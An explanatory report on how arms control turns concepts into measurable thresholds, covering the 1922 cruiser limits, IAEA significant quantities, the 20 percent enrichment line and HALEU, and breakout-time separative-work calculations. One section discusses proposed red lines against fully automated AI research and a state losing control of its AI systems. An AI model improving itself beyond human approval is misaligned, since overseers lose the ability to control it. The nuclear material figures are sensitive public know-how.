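# Arms-control precedents for turning qualitative concepts into measurable treaty thresholds

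## The parts of a treaty threshold

In arms control, states agree to limit weapons, or the materials and technology used to make them. Agreements have covered warships, nuclear and chemical weapons, missiles and, through export rules, computers. Most began with a concern that is easy to state, such as that a country should not hold enough material for a bomb, or that nobody should sell a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Inspectors cannot verify compliance with something so general, but they can weigh uranium, measure a hull or read a seismograph. Negotiators therefore have to replace the concern with a quantity or a list, agree how to measure it, and decide what happens when a state exceeds the limit.

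A measurable substitute never exactly matches the concept it stands for, and much of the history of arms control consists of disputes over the difference. For example, a skilled team may need less material for a bomb than the official figure, and a rocket built to launch weather satellites may fly as far as a weapon.

### Six parts, and a limit on cruisers

Any limit of this kind has six parts. The *concept* is what states care about. The *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the concept. The *value*, or threshold, is the point on the proxy's scale at which a rule begins to apply. The *counting rule* is the agreed method for measuring the proxy in a given case. The *revision procedure* is how states change the threshold or list after adopting it. The *consequence* is what follows from crossing the threshold.

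The Washington Naval Treaty illustrates all six parts and requires no physics to understand. The United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan signed it on 6 February 1922 to curb a naval building race. It limited cruisers, the fast, medium-sized warships that ranked below battleships. No cruiser could displace more than 10,000 tons, and no new one could carry a gun with a bore wider than 8 inches.

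The concept behind those two numbers was the distinction between capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), which fight in the main line of battle, and auxiliary ships, which support them. The New Zealand delegate's official report, available online from the National Library of New Zealand, traces the whole scheme of the treaty to this distinction. Naval officers could usually tell the two types apart on sight. But the treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships, and a government could have evaded that limit by passing off a small battleship as a large cruiser.

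Negotiators picked two proxies, displacement (the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight) and the calibre of the largest gun. Neither measures fighting power, which also depends on armour, speed and accuracy of fire, but a foreign naval attaché can estimate both fairly well from a photograph and a dockyard visit. A ship that exceeded either threshold counted as a capital ship, so a navy could not evade the rule by mounting battleship guns on a light hull.

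Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, traces the value of the cruiser limit to the British Hawkins class. The negotiators started from an existing ship, which was much simpler than working out how large a cruiser must be to threaten a battle fleet.

The counting rule in the official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), uses "standard displacement", measured in tons of 2,240 pounds. This is the weight of the ship complete, manned and ready for sea, with its ammunition, provisions and the crew's drinking water on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Leaving out the fuel suited any navy that had to cross oceans, because the oil a cruiser carried did not count towards its 10,000 tons, although the tanks did. Ships already in service kept the tonnage given by their own navy's method, so the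 treaty's tables mixed figures that had been calculated in different ways.

Any new warship above either limit, unless it was an aircraft carrier, was by definition a capital ship. Each power could build capital ships only to replace old ones, mostly not before November 1931, and within a fixed total: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. A 12,000-ton cruiser would therefore have counted against the tonnage a navy could use for battleships.

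The treaty had no inspectorate and no penalty clause. The parties had to send each other the keel dates, dimensions and standard displacement of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of their own cruisers. A government that suspected a rival of building over the limit could protest. If it thought changed circumstances had affected its security, it could ask for a conference. It could also end the treaty for all parties by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936.

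The powers also handled revision through conferences. Amendments needed the agreement of all five powers, and the United States had to call a meeting once the treaty had been in force for eight years, to consider what changes "technical and scientific developments" might require. The powers met sooner, mainly because the original limit applied only to each cruiser separately. According to the delegate's report to the New Zealand government, the treaty capped neither the number of cruisers nor their total tonnage. Britain had wanted to abolish submarines altogether. When that failed, the British delegation refused any cap on the ships that hunt them, recalling that nine or ten German submarines at a time had tied down some three thousand British craft during the war.

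Because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, navies built up to the size limit, and a maximum based on one British class became the normal size for a cruiser. A student history at StMU Research Scholars says of the American case that "the ceiling had become the floor." The Pensacola and Northampton classes both came in just under 10,000 tons and carried 8-inch guns.

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 partly repaired this. Its text, also at the National Library of New Zealand, divides cruisers into two groups by whether they carry a gun above 6.1 inches, and sets total tonnages by category. The 10,000-ton figure itself was later challenged. In February 1936, the Ashburton Guardian's *Smaller Cruisers* reported that a new conference was believed to have settled on 8,000 tons and six-inch guns, and that the British Admiralty had always thought 10,000 tons excessive. By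 then, fewer states were willing to be bound. Japan and Italy did not sign the treaty that came out of that conference, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier by purpose as well as tonnage, as a warship above 10,000 tons "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". The parties evidently did not trust the purpose test alone, because they also capped a carrier's guns. Naval Gazing explains the cap as a guard against somebody building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

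The parties also left out aircraft. The New Zealand delegate complained in the same official report that they had restricted the battleship while leaving potentially its most formidable enemy free to develop. Even if every navy had kept to its tonnage limit, the balance of power at sea would still have shifted.

### Four jobs a threshold can do

The cruiser limit was a legal limit, so a state that exceeded it without counting the ship as a capital ship violated the treaty. Arms-control thresholds serve at least three other purposes, and it is easy to misread a number by mistaking its intended purpose.

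An inspection goal is the amount that inspectors must be able to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It plans its inspections to detect the loss of that amount. A country with a large civilian nuclear programme may hold many significant quantities under inspection without breaking any rule.

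An export-licensing threshold applies to the seller. A company needs its government's permission to export a missile above a certain range or a computer above a certain speed, and the government may have promised its partners to refuse in most cases. The buyer has not necessarily done anything wrong, and a country that builds the same missile at home does not cross the threshold, which applies only to trade.

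A trigger is a threshold that, if crossed, is meant to bring a response from other states, up to the use of force. "Breakout time", the estimated time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, has come close to serving as a trigger in disputes over Iran. Triggers are often not set by treaty, and a government may announce one or only imply it.

The four jobs require different kinds of accuracy. If a legal limit is slightly off, lawyers and diplomats have years to argue about it, as they did with cruisers. A badly placed export line costs companies sales or lets some dangerous goods through. The main danger with an inspection goal is setting it too high, because a state could then divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the amount inspectors aim to detect. Errors are hardest to tolerate in a trigger, because the state watching the line has to learn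 of a crossing in time to act, often from intelligence and without the other side's help, and a false alarm may start a war.

One number can also serve more than one purpose. The Washington powers barred their shipyards from building warships for other countries beyond the limits they had accepted for themselves, so the 10,000-ton figure was also an absolute export limit, with no licences for exceptions. Those two uses were compatible, but a second use can also be inappropriate. For example, a newspaper can report a figure that an agency chose for planning inspections as the point at which a country "has the bomb", which makes it easier to treat that figure as grounds for an attack.

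### Treaties and export arrangements

The main regimes also differ in legal standing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 are treaties, so states that sign and ratify them are bound by international law. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the IAEA carries out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons outright, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a body set up for the purpose, carries out its inspections.

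The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996), which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, are voluntary export arrangements. Their members agree on common lists and guidelines, but each government applies these through its own export law and decides each licence itself. Neither arrangement has inspectors or places any duty on non-members, which include many of the countries whose programmes worry the members.

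Treaties and export-control arrangements differ most clearly in how they are revised. Changing a treaty's core terms generally requires a formal amendment and domestic ratification. Members of an export-control arrangement can change a technical entry at a meeting if none of them objects, and governments then update their regulations. This process suits fast-moving technology, but an agreement among suppliers carries less weight with a country that had no say in it.

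### A line at fully automated AI research

Some writers on artificial intelligence now want a threshold at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems carry out the whole cycle of AI research and development without depending on human researchers. Much of this work is slow and repetitive when people do it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes researchers adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing what models produce and looking for ways to get more out of the same hardware. Fully automated systems would do all of this, decide what to try next and design their own successors.

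*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguishes it from AI-assisted research, in which people still take part. It gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human pace, which in theory would equal the labour of a million researchers. The paper's argument requires only a tenfold overall speed-up, which would fit a decade of progress into a year.

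*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes a related red line, proposed by a group of international scientists in 2024, against any AI improving itself or another AI unless people had expressly approved the work and helped with it. It remained unclear what would count as meaningful approval. A manager could sign off every experiment while machines did all of the research, and the research would still be fully automated under the definition used here.

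Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state whose AI research ran far ahead in this way might gain the power to dominate its rivals, or might lose control of its systems and endanger everyone, so its rivals would have reason to stop it either way. They propose that states deter one another's "destabilizing AI projects" by threatening sabotage, ranging from covert interference with model training to attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States would need a line because such a threat works only if the other side has some idea of what would trigger it. In a post quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Hendrycks gave an example of such a red line: a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

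That would make it a trigger, the use in which mistakes do the most damage. So far the proposal has a concept and a consequence but no agreed proxy, value or counting rule, and it relies on continuing talks between the states concerned for any revision. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, holds that a red line must be something the deterring state can monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence can work without precise lines laid down in advance.

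## A bomb's worth of nuclear material: the IAEA significant quantity

The significant quantity began as an undefined phrase in a model agreement. Since 1972, the IAEA's inspection agreements with states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have followed a standard text, INFCIRC/153. The stated objective of these inspections, called safeguards, is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown". Because of that last phrase, inspectors do not have to prove what a government did with missing material. But Cochran (2005) points out in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the drafters defined neither "timely" nor "significant quantities".

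The most important materials are plutonium and uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel while the reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant can separate it chemically from the spent fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent. The IAEA classes uranium as high-enriched at 20 percent or more.

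### Four numbers for one phrase

The agency gave the problem to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts. After several years the panel had identified four parameters that needed numerical values: the significant quantity itself; the detection time, or longest acceptable gap between the removal of that amount and its discovery; the detection probability, or chance that inspectors notice such a removal; and the false-alarm rate, or chance that they report a removal that never happened. According to Cochran, the panel sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards in 1977. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms.

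The IAEA (2022) still uses the quantities from that period and lists them in its safeguards glossary. The table shows them with the agency's estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts. The last column gives the detection goals, as Cochran reports them, for states where the agency has not concluded that there is no hidden nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
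|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| High-enriched uranium (20 percent or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

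The agency calls the materials in the first three rows "direct use", because a state could make a bomb from them without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 is "indirect use".

The IAEA counts uranium by its uranium-235 content, so 25 kg of uranium-235 means about 27 kg of metal enriched to a weapons-grade 93.5 percent, or 125 kg at 20 percent. It counts plutonium by total weight, whatever the mix of isotopes, unless at least 80 percent is plutonium-238. The quantities allow for material lost in chemical processing and machining, so the IAEA warns readers not to confuse them with critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

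The times in the third column rest on pessimistic assumptions. The agency assumes that the state has already built every plant it needs, practised with substitute metals, and assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. The times exclude transport and final assembly. Cochran checked the estimate of 7 to 10 days against the Hiroshima bomb. The enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had probably not produced enough uranium for that bomb before about 14 July 1945, and the last finished parts left New Mexico by air on 26 July. If it took two days to move the metal between the sites, the Los Alamos laboratory must have made the last parts in nine days or less.

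Cochran found the detection goals harder to explain. A prepared state could finish its bomb parts in ten days, but inspectors could take four weeks to discover the loss and still meet their goal. Shortening the goal to a week would not help much, because the IAEA's staff would still have to write a report, its board would have to take the matter to the UN Security Council, and governments would have to apply pressure, all within days. Cochran concluded that no inspection schedule can give timely warning for separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium, and that states without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of either. In practice, inspectors came less often than even the existing goals required, because the agency was short of money and member states resisted.

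### The American cable of October 1977

The best record of where such figures came from is American. *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978) describes how the US government settled its own proposals. Shea and Smith headed two offices of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian nuclear regulator. They wrote to the commissioners because the State Department had sent a cable on the subject without the NRC's clearance.

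In 1977 an informal committee from four agencies was preparing advice for Carl Bennett, the American member of SAGSI. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which supplied most of the figures, meant to have an official position ready for SAGSI's meeting on 28 September but missed the date. It then circulated a draft, accepting some of the NRC's suggestions but rejecting several major ones. On 7 October the NRC staff proposed that the government write a report to support the numbers. The other agencies thought there was no time, because they wanted the United States on record before talks with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency. The State Department sent the cable on 23 October, two days before discussions began in Europe.

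The quantities in the cable are the ones the IAEA uses today: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in more enriched uranium and 75 kg in less enriched uranium. Its drafters added that 100 kg would do as well as 75. They wanted a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting the loss of one of these quantities within a year for plutonium and more enriched uranium, and a 90 percent chance for less enriched uranium. The chance of a false alarm was to be between 1 and 5 percent. They also asked for surveillance that could reveal the removal of separated material within a week, whereas the IAEA later adopted a goal of a month.

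Shea and Smith told their commissioners that nobody had done a formal study to arrive at these criteria or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another. This is good evidence about the American proposal but weaker evidence about the IAEA's own figures, because SAGSI had worked on the problem for years and may have had calculations that the NRC staff never saw. Still, the quantities match exactly, and the same committee had been advising the American member all year. Any separate technical basis for 8, 25 and 75 would have had to produce the same numbers that the United States had chosen without a formal study.

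In detailed comments sent to the commissioners with the memo, the staff made early versions of most later criticisms. One was that the goals for high-enriched and less enriched uranium were inconsistent. A state can build a bomb directly from 25 kg of uranium-235 in high-enriched form, but the staff held that no amount of the less enriched material would work without more processing. A goal of 75 kg for that material, only three times higher, therefore seemed disproportionately strict to them. They wrote that either the figure for high-enriched uranium was too high or the figure for less enriched uranium was too low.

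The staff also worried that people might take a published goal to mean that a state could divert smaller amounts without causing concern. For example, a government that removed 7 kg of plutonium a year would stay below an annual goal of 8 kg but have 14 kg after two years. They insisted that repeated small diversions mattered and that nobody should treat the goal as a tolerable loss.

The other comments reflected a disagreement about the purpose of a goal. The cable argued that the IAEA should not relax its goals to suit its current abilities, because the gap between the two would show where it needed more money and research. The NRC staff agreed that a goal should be a target, but thought there should be some foreseeable way of reaching it. They feared that impractical numbers would turn people against numerical goals altogether.

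### When the accounting error is as large as a bomb

The staff had good reason to doubt that inspectors could reach the plutonium goal. Inspectors audit a reprocessing plant by adding the measured inputs to the opening stock, subtracting the measured outputs, and comparing the result with the stock they find in the plant. The difference, called material unaccounted for, is almost never zero, even when no plutonium has been diverted, because every measurement has some error and some plutonium stays behind in pipes and tanks.

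Cochran estimates that a reprocessing plant's accounts are off by roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through it. Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1 percent plutonium, so a pilot plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium. Its yearly accounts will be off by 4 to 8 kg, or half to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants handle ten times as much, about 8,000 kg a year, and their accounts will be off by 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities. By Cochran's estimate, a state could take one significant quantity from the pilot plant over a year, or from the large plant in about a month, with little risk of detection by inspectors unless somebody informed on the operation.

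The other two SAGSI numbers, detection probability and the false-alarm rate, help show how serious this is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the error at the pilot plant follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 kg. Inspectors who accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm must ignore any shortfall below about 13 kg (1.645 standard deviations), because a larger one will appear about once in twenty years even if nothing has been removed. If the state removes 8 kg, the recorded shortfall will exceed 13 kg only about a quarter of the time. With a standard deviation of 4 kg, the chance of detection rises to 64 percent.

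To detect the loss of 8 kg with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the standard deviation can be at most

8 kg ÷ (1.645 + 1.645) ≈ 2.4 kg.

That is 0.3 percent of the plutonium passing through the pilot plant in a year, but only 0.03 percent at the large one. If the standard deviation at the large plant is 80 kg, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg is about 6 percent, barely above the 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Inspectors could catch more diversions by lowering the alarm threshold, but they would accuse honest operators more often. The NRC staff pointed out that some of the combinations allowed by the American cable might be "virtually impossible". They suspected that no country with a reprocessing plant of 100 tonnes a year or more could meet the plutonium goal.

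A state can hide a removal of nuclear material by taking no more than its accounts would normally fail to explain. The IAEA lists this among known concealment methods as "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

One remedy is to take inventory more often, so that less material passes through the plant between counts. The cable called for an inventory at least every three months wherever yearly accounts could not meet the plutonium goal. But about 2,000 kg would still pass through the large plant each quarter. At the same percentage error, the accounts would be off by 10 to 20 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

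The agency also uses seals and cameras. INFCIRC/153 treats these as a complement to accounting, but at a large plant inspectors have to rely on them heavily. The American drafters wanted surveillance good enough to ensure that nothing entered or left a reprocessing plant without the inspectors' knowledge. The NRC staff said this would mean watching every building continuously and searching every person and package entering or leaving. They doubted that this was practical, or that existing safeguards agreements allowed it.

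### The case for a smaller number

Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and high-enriched uranium had no valid technical basis. They wanted them reduced by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of high-enriched uranium.

The NRDC's estimates depend on the designers' skill and the size of the explosion they want. For a yield of 1 kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), the group estimated that a highly capable team needs about 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, while a team with low technical capability needs 3 kg or 8 kg. For 20 kilotons, somewhat more than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, the estimates are 3 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium for the highly capable team, and 6 kg or 16 kg for the less capable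 one.

The factor of eight therefore applies to an expert team that accepts a small explosion. For beginners who want a bomb of the Hiroshima or Nagasaki class, the same estimates are about three quarters of the official plutonium figure and nearly two thirds of the uranium one, before allowing for losses in manufacture. For a first bomb built by inexperienced people, the official 8 kg and 25 kg look cautious but not absurd. But the official definition asks for the amount at which the possibility of a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". If an expert team can make a 1-kiloton bomb from 1 kg, that possibility cannot be excluded at 2 kg, so the NRDC is right on a literal reading.

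The US government does not use a single figure for a bomb's worth of nuclear material. The Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary (Moore 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*).

The IAEA uses the significant quantity to plan inspections, which have to be frequent enough that a state cannot divert that much material between two visits. Moore argues that much of the confusion about the number comes from reading it as a fact about bombs, and says it is wrong to describe it as either the material in one Nagasaki-type weapon or the minimum a weapon requires. If the agency cut the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. That would greatly increase the cost of safeguards for the chronically underfunded agency, which makes any change a political matter among its members.

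Doubling is a rule of thumb that suits a plant where material could leak away steadily, but the one-month goal for separated plutonium is based on how quickly a state could shape the metal, and a smaller quantity would not obviously change that. However, Moore omits a drawback of a lower figure, shown by the reprocessing example. With a goal of 4 kg, the standard deviation of a plant's accounts could be no more than 1.2 kg, and with the NRDC's 1 kg it could be only 0.3 kg. Even the pilot plant would need accounts accurate to 0.04 percent. A lower figure would describe the danger better, but at many plants inspectors would have no means of meeting it.

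None of this makes the present figure safe. Moore accepts that if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without reaching the IAEA's figure, the system arguably has a gap, which governments should acknowledge and keep under review. The obstacle to changing the figure is not legal, because no treaty contains the numbers, the IAEA accepted them as guidelines, and it states that its glossary has no legal status.

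The IAEA has kept the significant quantity while changing much of how it carries out inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and the main worry shifted from material missing at declared plants to material that a state had never declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information, for states that agree to it. The agency has since moved towards a separate inspection plan for each state, and it may accept longer detection times where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Its analysts now trace the routes by which a state could get material for a bomb, but the agency still defines the end of each route as one significant quantity in metal form.

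### The 20 percent line

The threshold between high-enriched and low-enriched uranium has become more contentious than the quantities. At exactly 20 percent enrichment, a significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium, and the goal is to detect its loss within a month unless the fuel is irradiated. At 19.75 percent, a significant quantity is 380 kg, and the goal is to detect its loss within a year. The material hardly changes between those two points, and the amount needed for a bomb rises gradually as enrichment falls.

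American officials understood this when they first drew the line. In 1954 the United States was preparing to export research reactors, and the Atomic Energy Commission asked how enriched their fuel could safely be. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* quotes the answer (the initials stand for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts). Lawrence Hafstad, the commission's director of reactor development, relayed advice from Los Alamos that uranium of 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. Hafstad recommended exporting nothing above 20 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, a country could have fuel as long as its total holding of uranium, in kilograms, stayed below

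2 ÷ C^1.7,

where C is the enrichment written as a fraction. The formula allows 100 kg at 10 percent and 31 kg at 20 percent. Hafstad's rule thus used two proxies, enrichment and quantity, and the permitted quantity shrank as the enrichment rose.

Early exports followed the rule, but the government later abandoned the limit on quantity. According to IPFM, it also ignored the 20 percent limit for part of the Cold War, when it exported research reactors to win allies, including some that ran on weapons-grade uranium, enriched above 90 percent. It revived the 20 percent limit for new reactor exports after India's first nuclear test in 1974.

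Separately, a study in the mid-1960s led the US Atomic Energy Commission to exempt uranium below 20 percent enrichment from its domestic security rules, whatever the amount (Kemp, Lyman and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). The reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that a single research reactor held too little such uranium for a bomb, and that regulators thought simultaneous thefts from several reactors implausible. The industry panel that shaped the commission's views also expected the world to run on plutonium, a far better bomb material, which would have made the extra risk from this uranium seem slight.

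In the October 1977 cable, the State Department proposed to lower the start of the stricter category to 10 percent, though it was prepared to accept 20, and opposed an intermediate category. The NRC staff objected that the State Department had given no reason in the cable for departing from American domestic rules, and recommended 20 percent "in the absence of any additional information". The IAEA's threshold has remained at 20 percent. The proposal attracted little public notice until the cable's recent declassification. In a November 2025 article excerpted in CND Salisbury's *'HALEU' type of Uranium and Weapons risk* (2025), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued that the proposal strengthened the case for concern about new reactor fuels.

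Those fuels are high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), usually defined as uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, although some definitions start at 5. Many proposed reactors need it. Very small reactors lose so many neutrons that they cannot start without it, and more uranium-235 makes almost any design easier. Most designers therefore choose 19.75 percent, much as navies after 1922 built cruisers of just under 10,000 tons. Lyman told Maize, in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons*, that TerraPower's Natrium reactor will use fuel averaging 18.5 percent and Oklo's small Aurora reactor will use 19.75 percent.

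Kemp and colleagues argue that such reactors bring back the danger that Hafstad's limit on quantity was meant to prevent. Uranium enriched above about 6 percent can sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb requires, but at that level the mass needed would be prohibitively large. They estimate that a practical weapon becomes possible above about 12 percent, using inputs from open sources and a formula from the wartime bomb project that relates the energy of an explosion to the size of the core and the speed of the chain reaction. At 19.75 percent, between several hundred kilograms and about 1,000 kg could match or exceed the Hiroshima bomb's 15 kilotons. A thousand kilograms of the metal would make a ball 46 cm across. The complete weapon would be too heavy for most missiles, but an aircraft, a van or a boat could carry it.

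They also address the problem that uranium-238, which makes up most of this fuel, gives off stray neutrons that can set off the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. The problem is about 300 times worse in a critical mass of plutonium from power reactors than in a critical mass of this fuel, yet bomb designers have made such plutonium explode. This supports the view that a HALEU bomb is possible, but does not show how hard one would be to build. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, acknowledges that American national laboratories have called such a weapon impractical but not impossible in published reports.

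A single reactor could hold enough HALEU for a bomb, and a country with a stock of the fuel would be "only days away" from one, according to Kemp and colleagues. They asked Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review, and suggested limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 or 12 percent enrichment. They also said that operators using richer fuel in quantities that mattered should guard it as strictly as weapons-usable uranium. Current HALEU rules are designed to detect a theft early, while the strictest rules are designed to prevent it. Lyman has since proposed that the strictest protection, known as Category I, should start at about 20 kg of uranium-235, or roughly 100 kg of fuel at 19.75 percent enrichment.

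The IAEA's significant quantity for such fuel, 380 kg, is within the range that the *Science* article gives for a bomb. If the article's estimates are right, the quantity may need less correction than the time allowed for detecting a loss. The agency allows a year because it assumes that the state must first enrich the uranium further, but a state that could use the fuel without further enrichment would skip that step.

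The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, replied in an open letter that the article offered no new information to justify a change. It said research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence of an attempt to divert it. The society thought a HALEU bomb would be very complex to engineer, and impossible with some types of fuel. It called the phrase about being days from a bomb inflammatory and unsupported. It also said that the United States should not change an international threshold by itself, and that a study should not start with its conclusion already decided.

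These objections vary in strength. The safety record comes from research reactors with small cores, so it is weak evidence about power reactors that contain tonnes of the fuel. Kemp and colleagues made this point in a reply printed in *Science* in January 2025, and added that the United States had historically done the early studies on which international standards drew. They had also put the threshold for a finite critical mass near 6 percent enrichment and the limit for a practical weapon near 12 percent, so the society was wrong to accuse them of calling any uranium with a finite critical mass usable in weapons. But the society was right that the article prejudged the review, since it described a lower limit as a key outcome. Its complaint about "days" is also partly justified. That estimate matches the IAEA's 7 to 10 days for metal only if the state has already designed, built and tested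 everything else, and fuel in other chemical forms would take longer.

Neither side could settle the matter with public information, and both looked to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. Its head, Jill Hruby, wrote in a January 2025 letter to *Science*, republished by the NNSA (2025), that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Hruby listed enrichment, the type of reactor, and the quantity and form of the fuel as factors that affect the risk, and an enrichment percentage measures only the first.

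Hruby left office that month with the change of administration. IPFM reported at the time that the study was still expected to go ahead, while Maize described the nuclear industry as pushing back against it. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no announcement that the study had begun, ended or been cancelled. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, a webinar in a 2026 series, covered new fuels and proliferation in general but was not the promised assessment.

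Meanwhile, the government has been helping to build an industry based on the existing line. In August 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that the Energy Department had awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to produce HALEU in the United States. In NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), the agency's nonproliferation office described diluting surplus weapons-usable uranium to make HALEU for industry. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Distribute Third Round of HALEU to NASA and Radiant* (2026), the latest conditional commitments cover a mission to Mars and a small reactor for an Air Force base. Kemp and colleagues had asked for a quick review partly so that companies would know the fuel's security risks before committing their designs to it.

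## Breakout time: measuring how close a state is

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. A government watching a rival's enrichment plant usually worries more about this than about the amount of material, which is what a significant quantity measures. Analysts can estimate breakout time from a few things inspectors already count, and it became a central number in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

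### Measuring the work of enrichment

Iran enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. Each centrifuge separates the isotopes only slightly, so engineers connect many in a cascade. The cascade takes in natural or partly enriched uranium as feed and splits it into an enriched product and a depleted remainder called tails.

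Neither kilograms nor percentages measure the effort this takes. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Separation Theory*, gives the example of a centrifuge filled with a single isotope, which would run exactly as usual but enrich nothing. In 1941 the physicist Paul Dirac dealt with the problem by giving uranium a value per kilogram that depends only on its enrichment. Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, uses an equivalent form of the modern function:

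V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)),

where x is the share of uranium-235. The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as either becomes purer. Separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what went in:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F).

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and the result is in separative work units. Since the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, P and the enrichments determine the other two masses: F = P(x_P − x_T)/(x_F − x_T), and T = F − P.

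Consider one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, at 90 percent enrichment. That is 27.8 kg of uranium. A plant that starts from natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaves tails of 0.3 percent needs 6,062 kg of feed and discards 6,035 kg. The work is

27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,360 units.

If the plant starts from 60 percent material and leaves tails of 20 percent, it needs only 48.6 kg of feed and discards 20.8 kg:

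27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62 units.

The second job takes about 1 percent of the work of the first. Part of the saving comes from leaving a good deal of uranium-235 in the tails, which are still 20 percent enriched. Stripping the tails to 0.3 percent would reduce the feed needed to 42 kg but double the work, so a government in a hurry would accept the waste.

The table removes that complication by keeping the tails at 0.3 percent throughout. It shows the work needed to turn natural uranium into a batch containing 25 kg of uranium-235 at each enrichment.

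| Enrichment | Uranium in the batch | Separative work | Share of the work to reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent | 681 kg | 3,170 units | 59 percent |
| 5 percent | 500 kg | 3,600 units | 67 percent |
| 20 percent | 125 kg | 4,790 units | 89 percent |
| 60 percent | 42 kg | 5,220 units | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 28 kg | 5,360 units | 100 percent |

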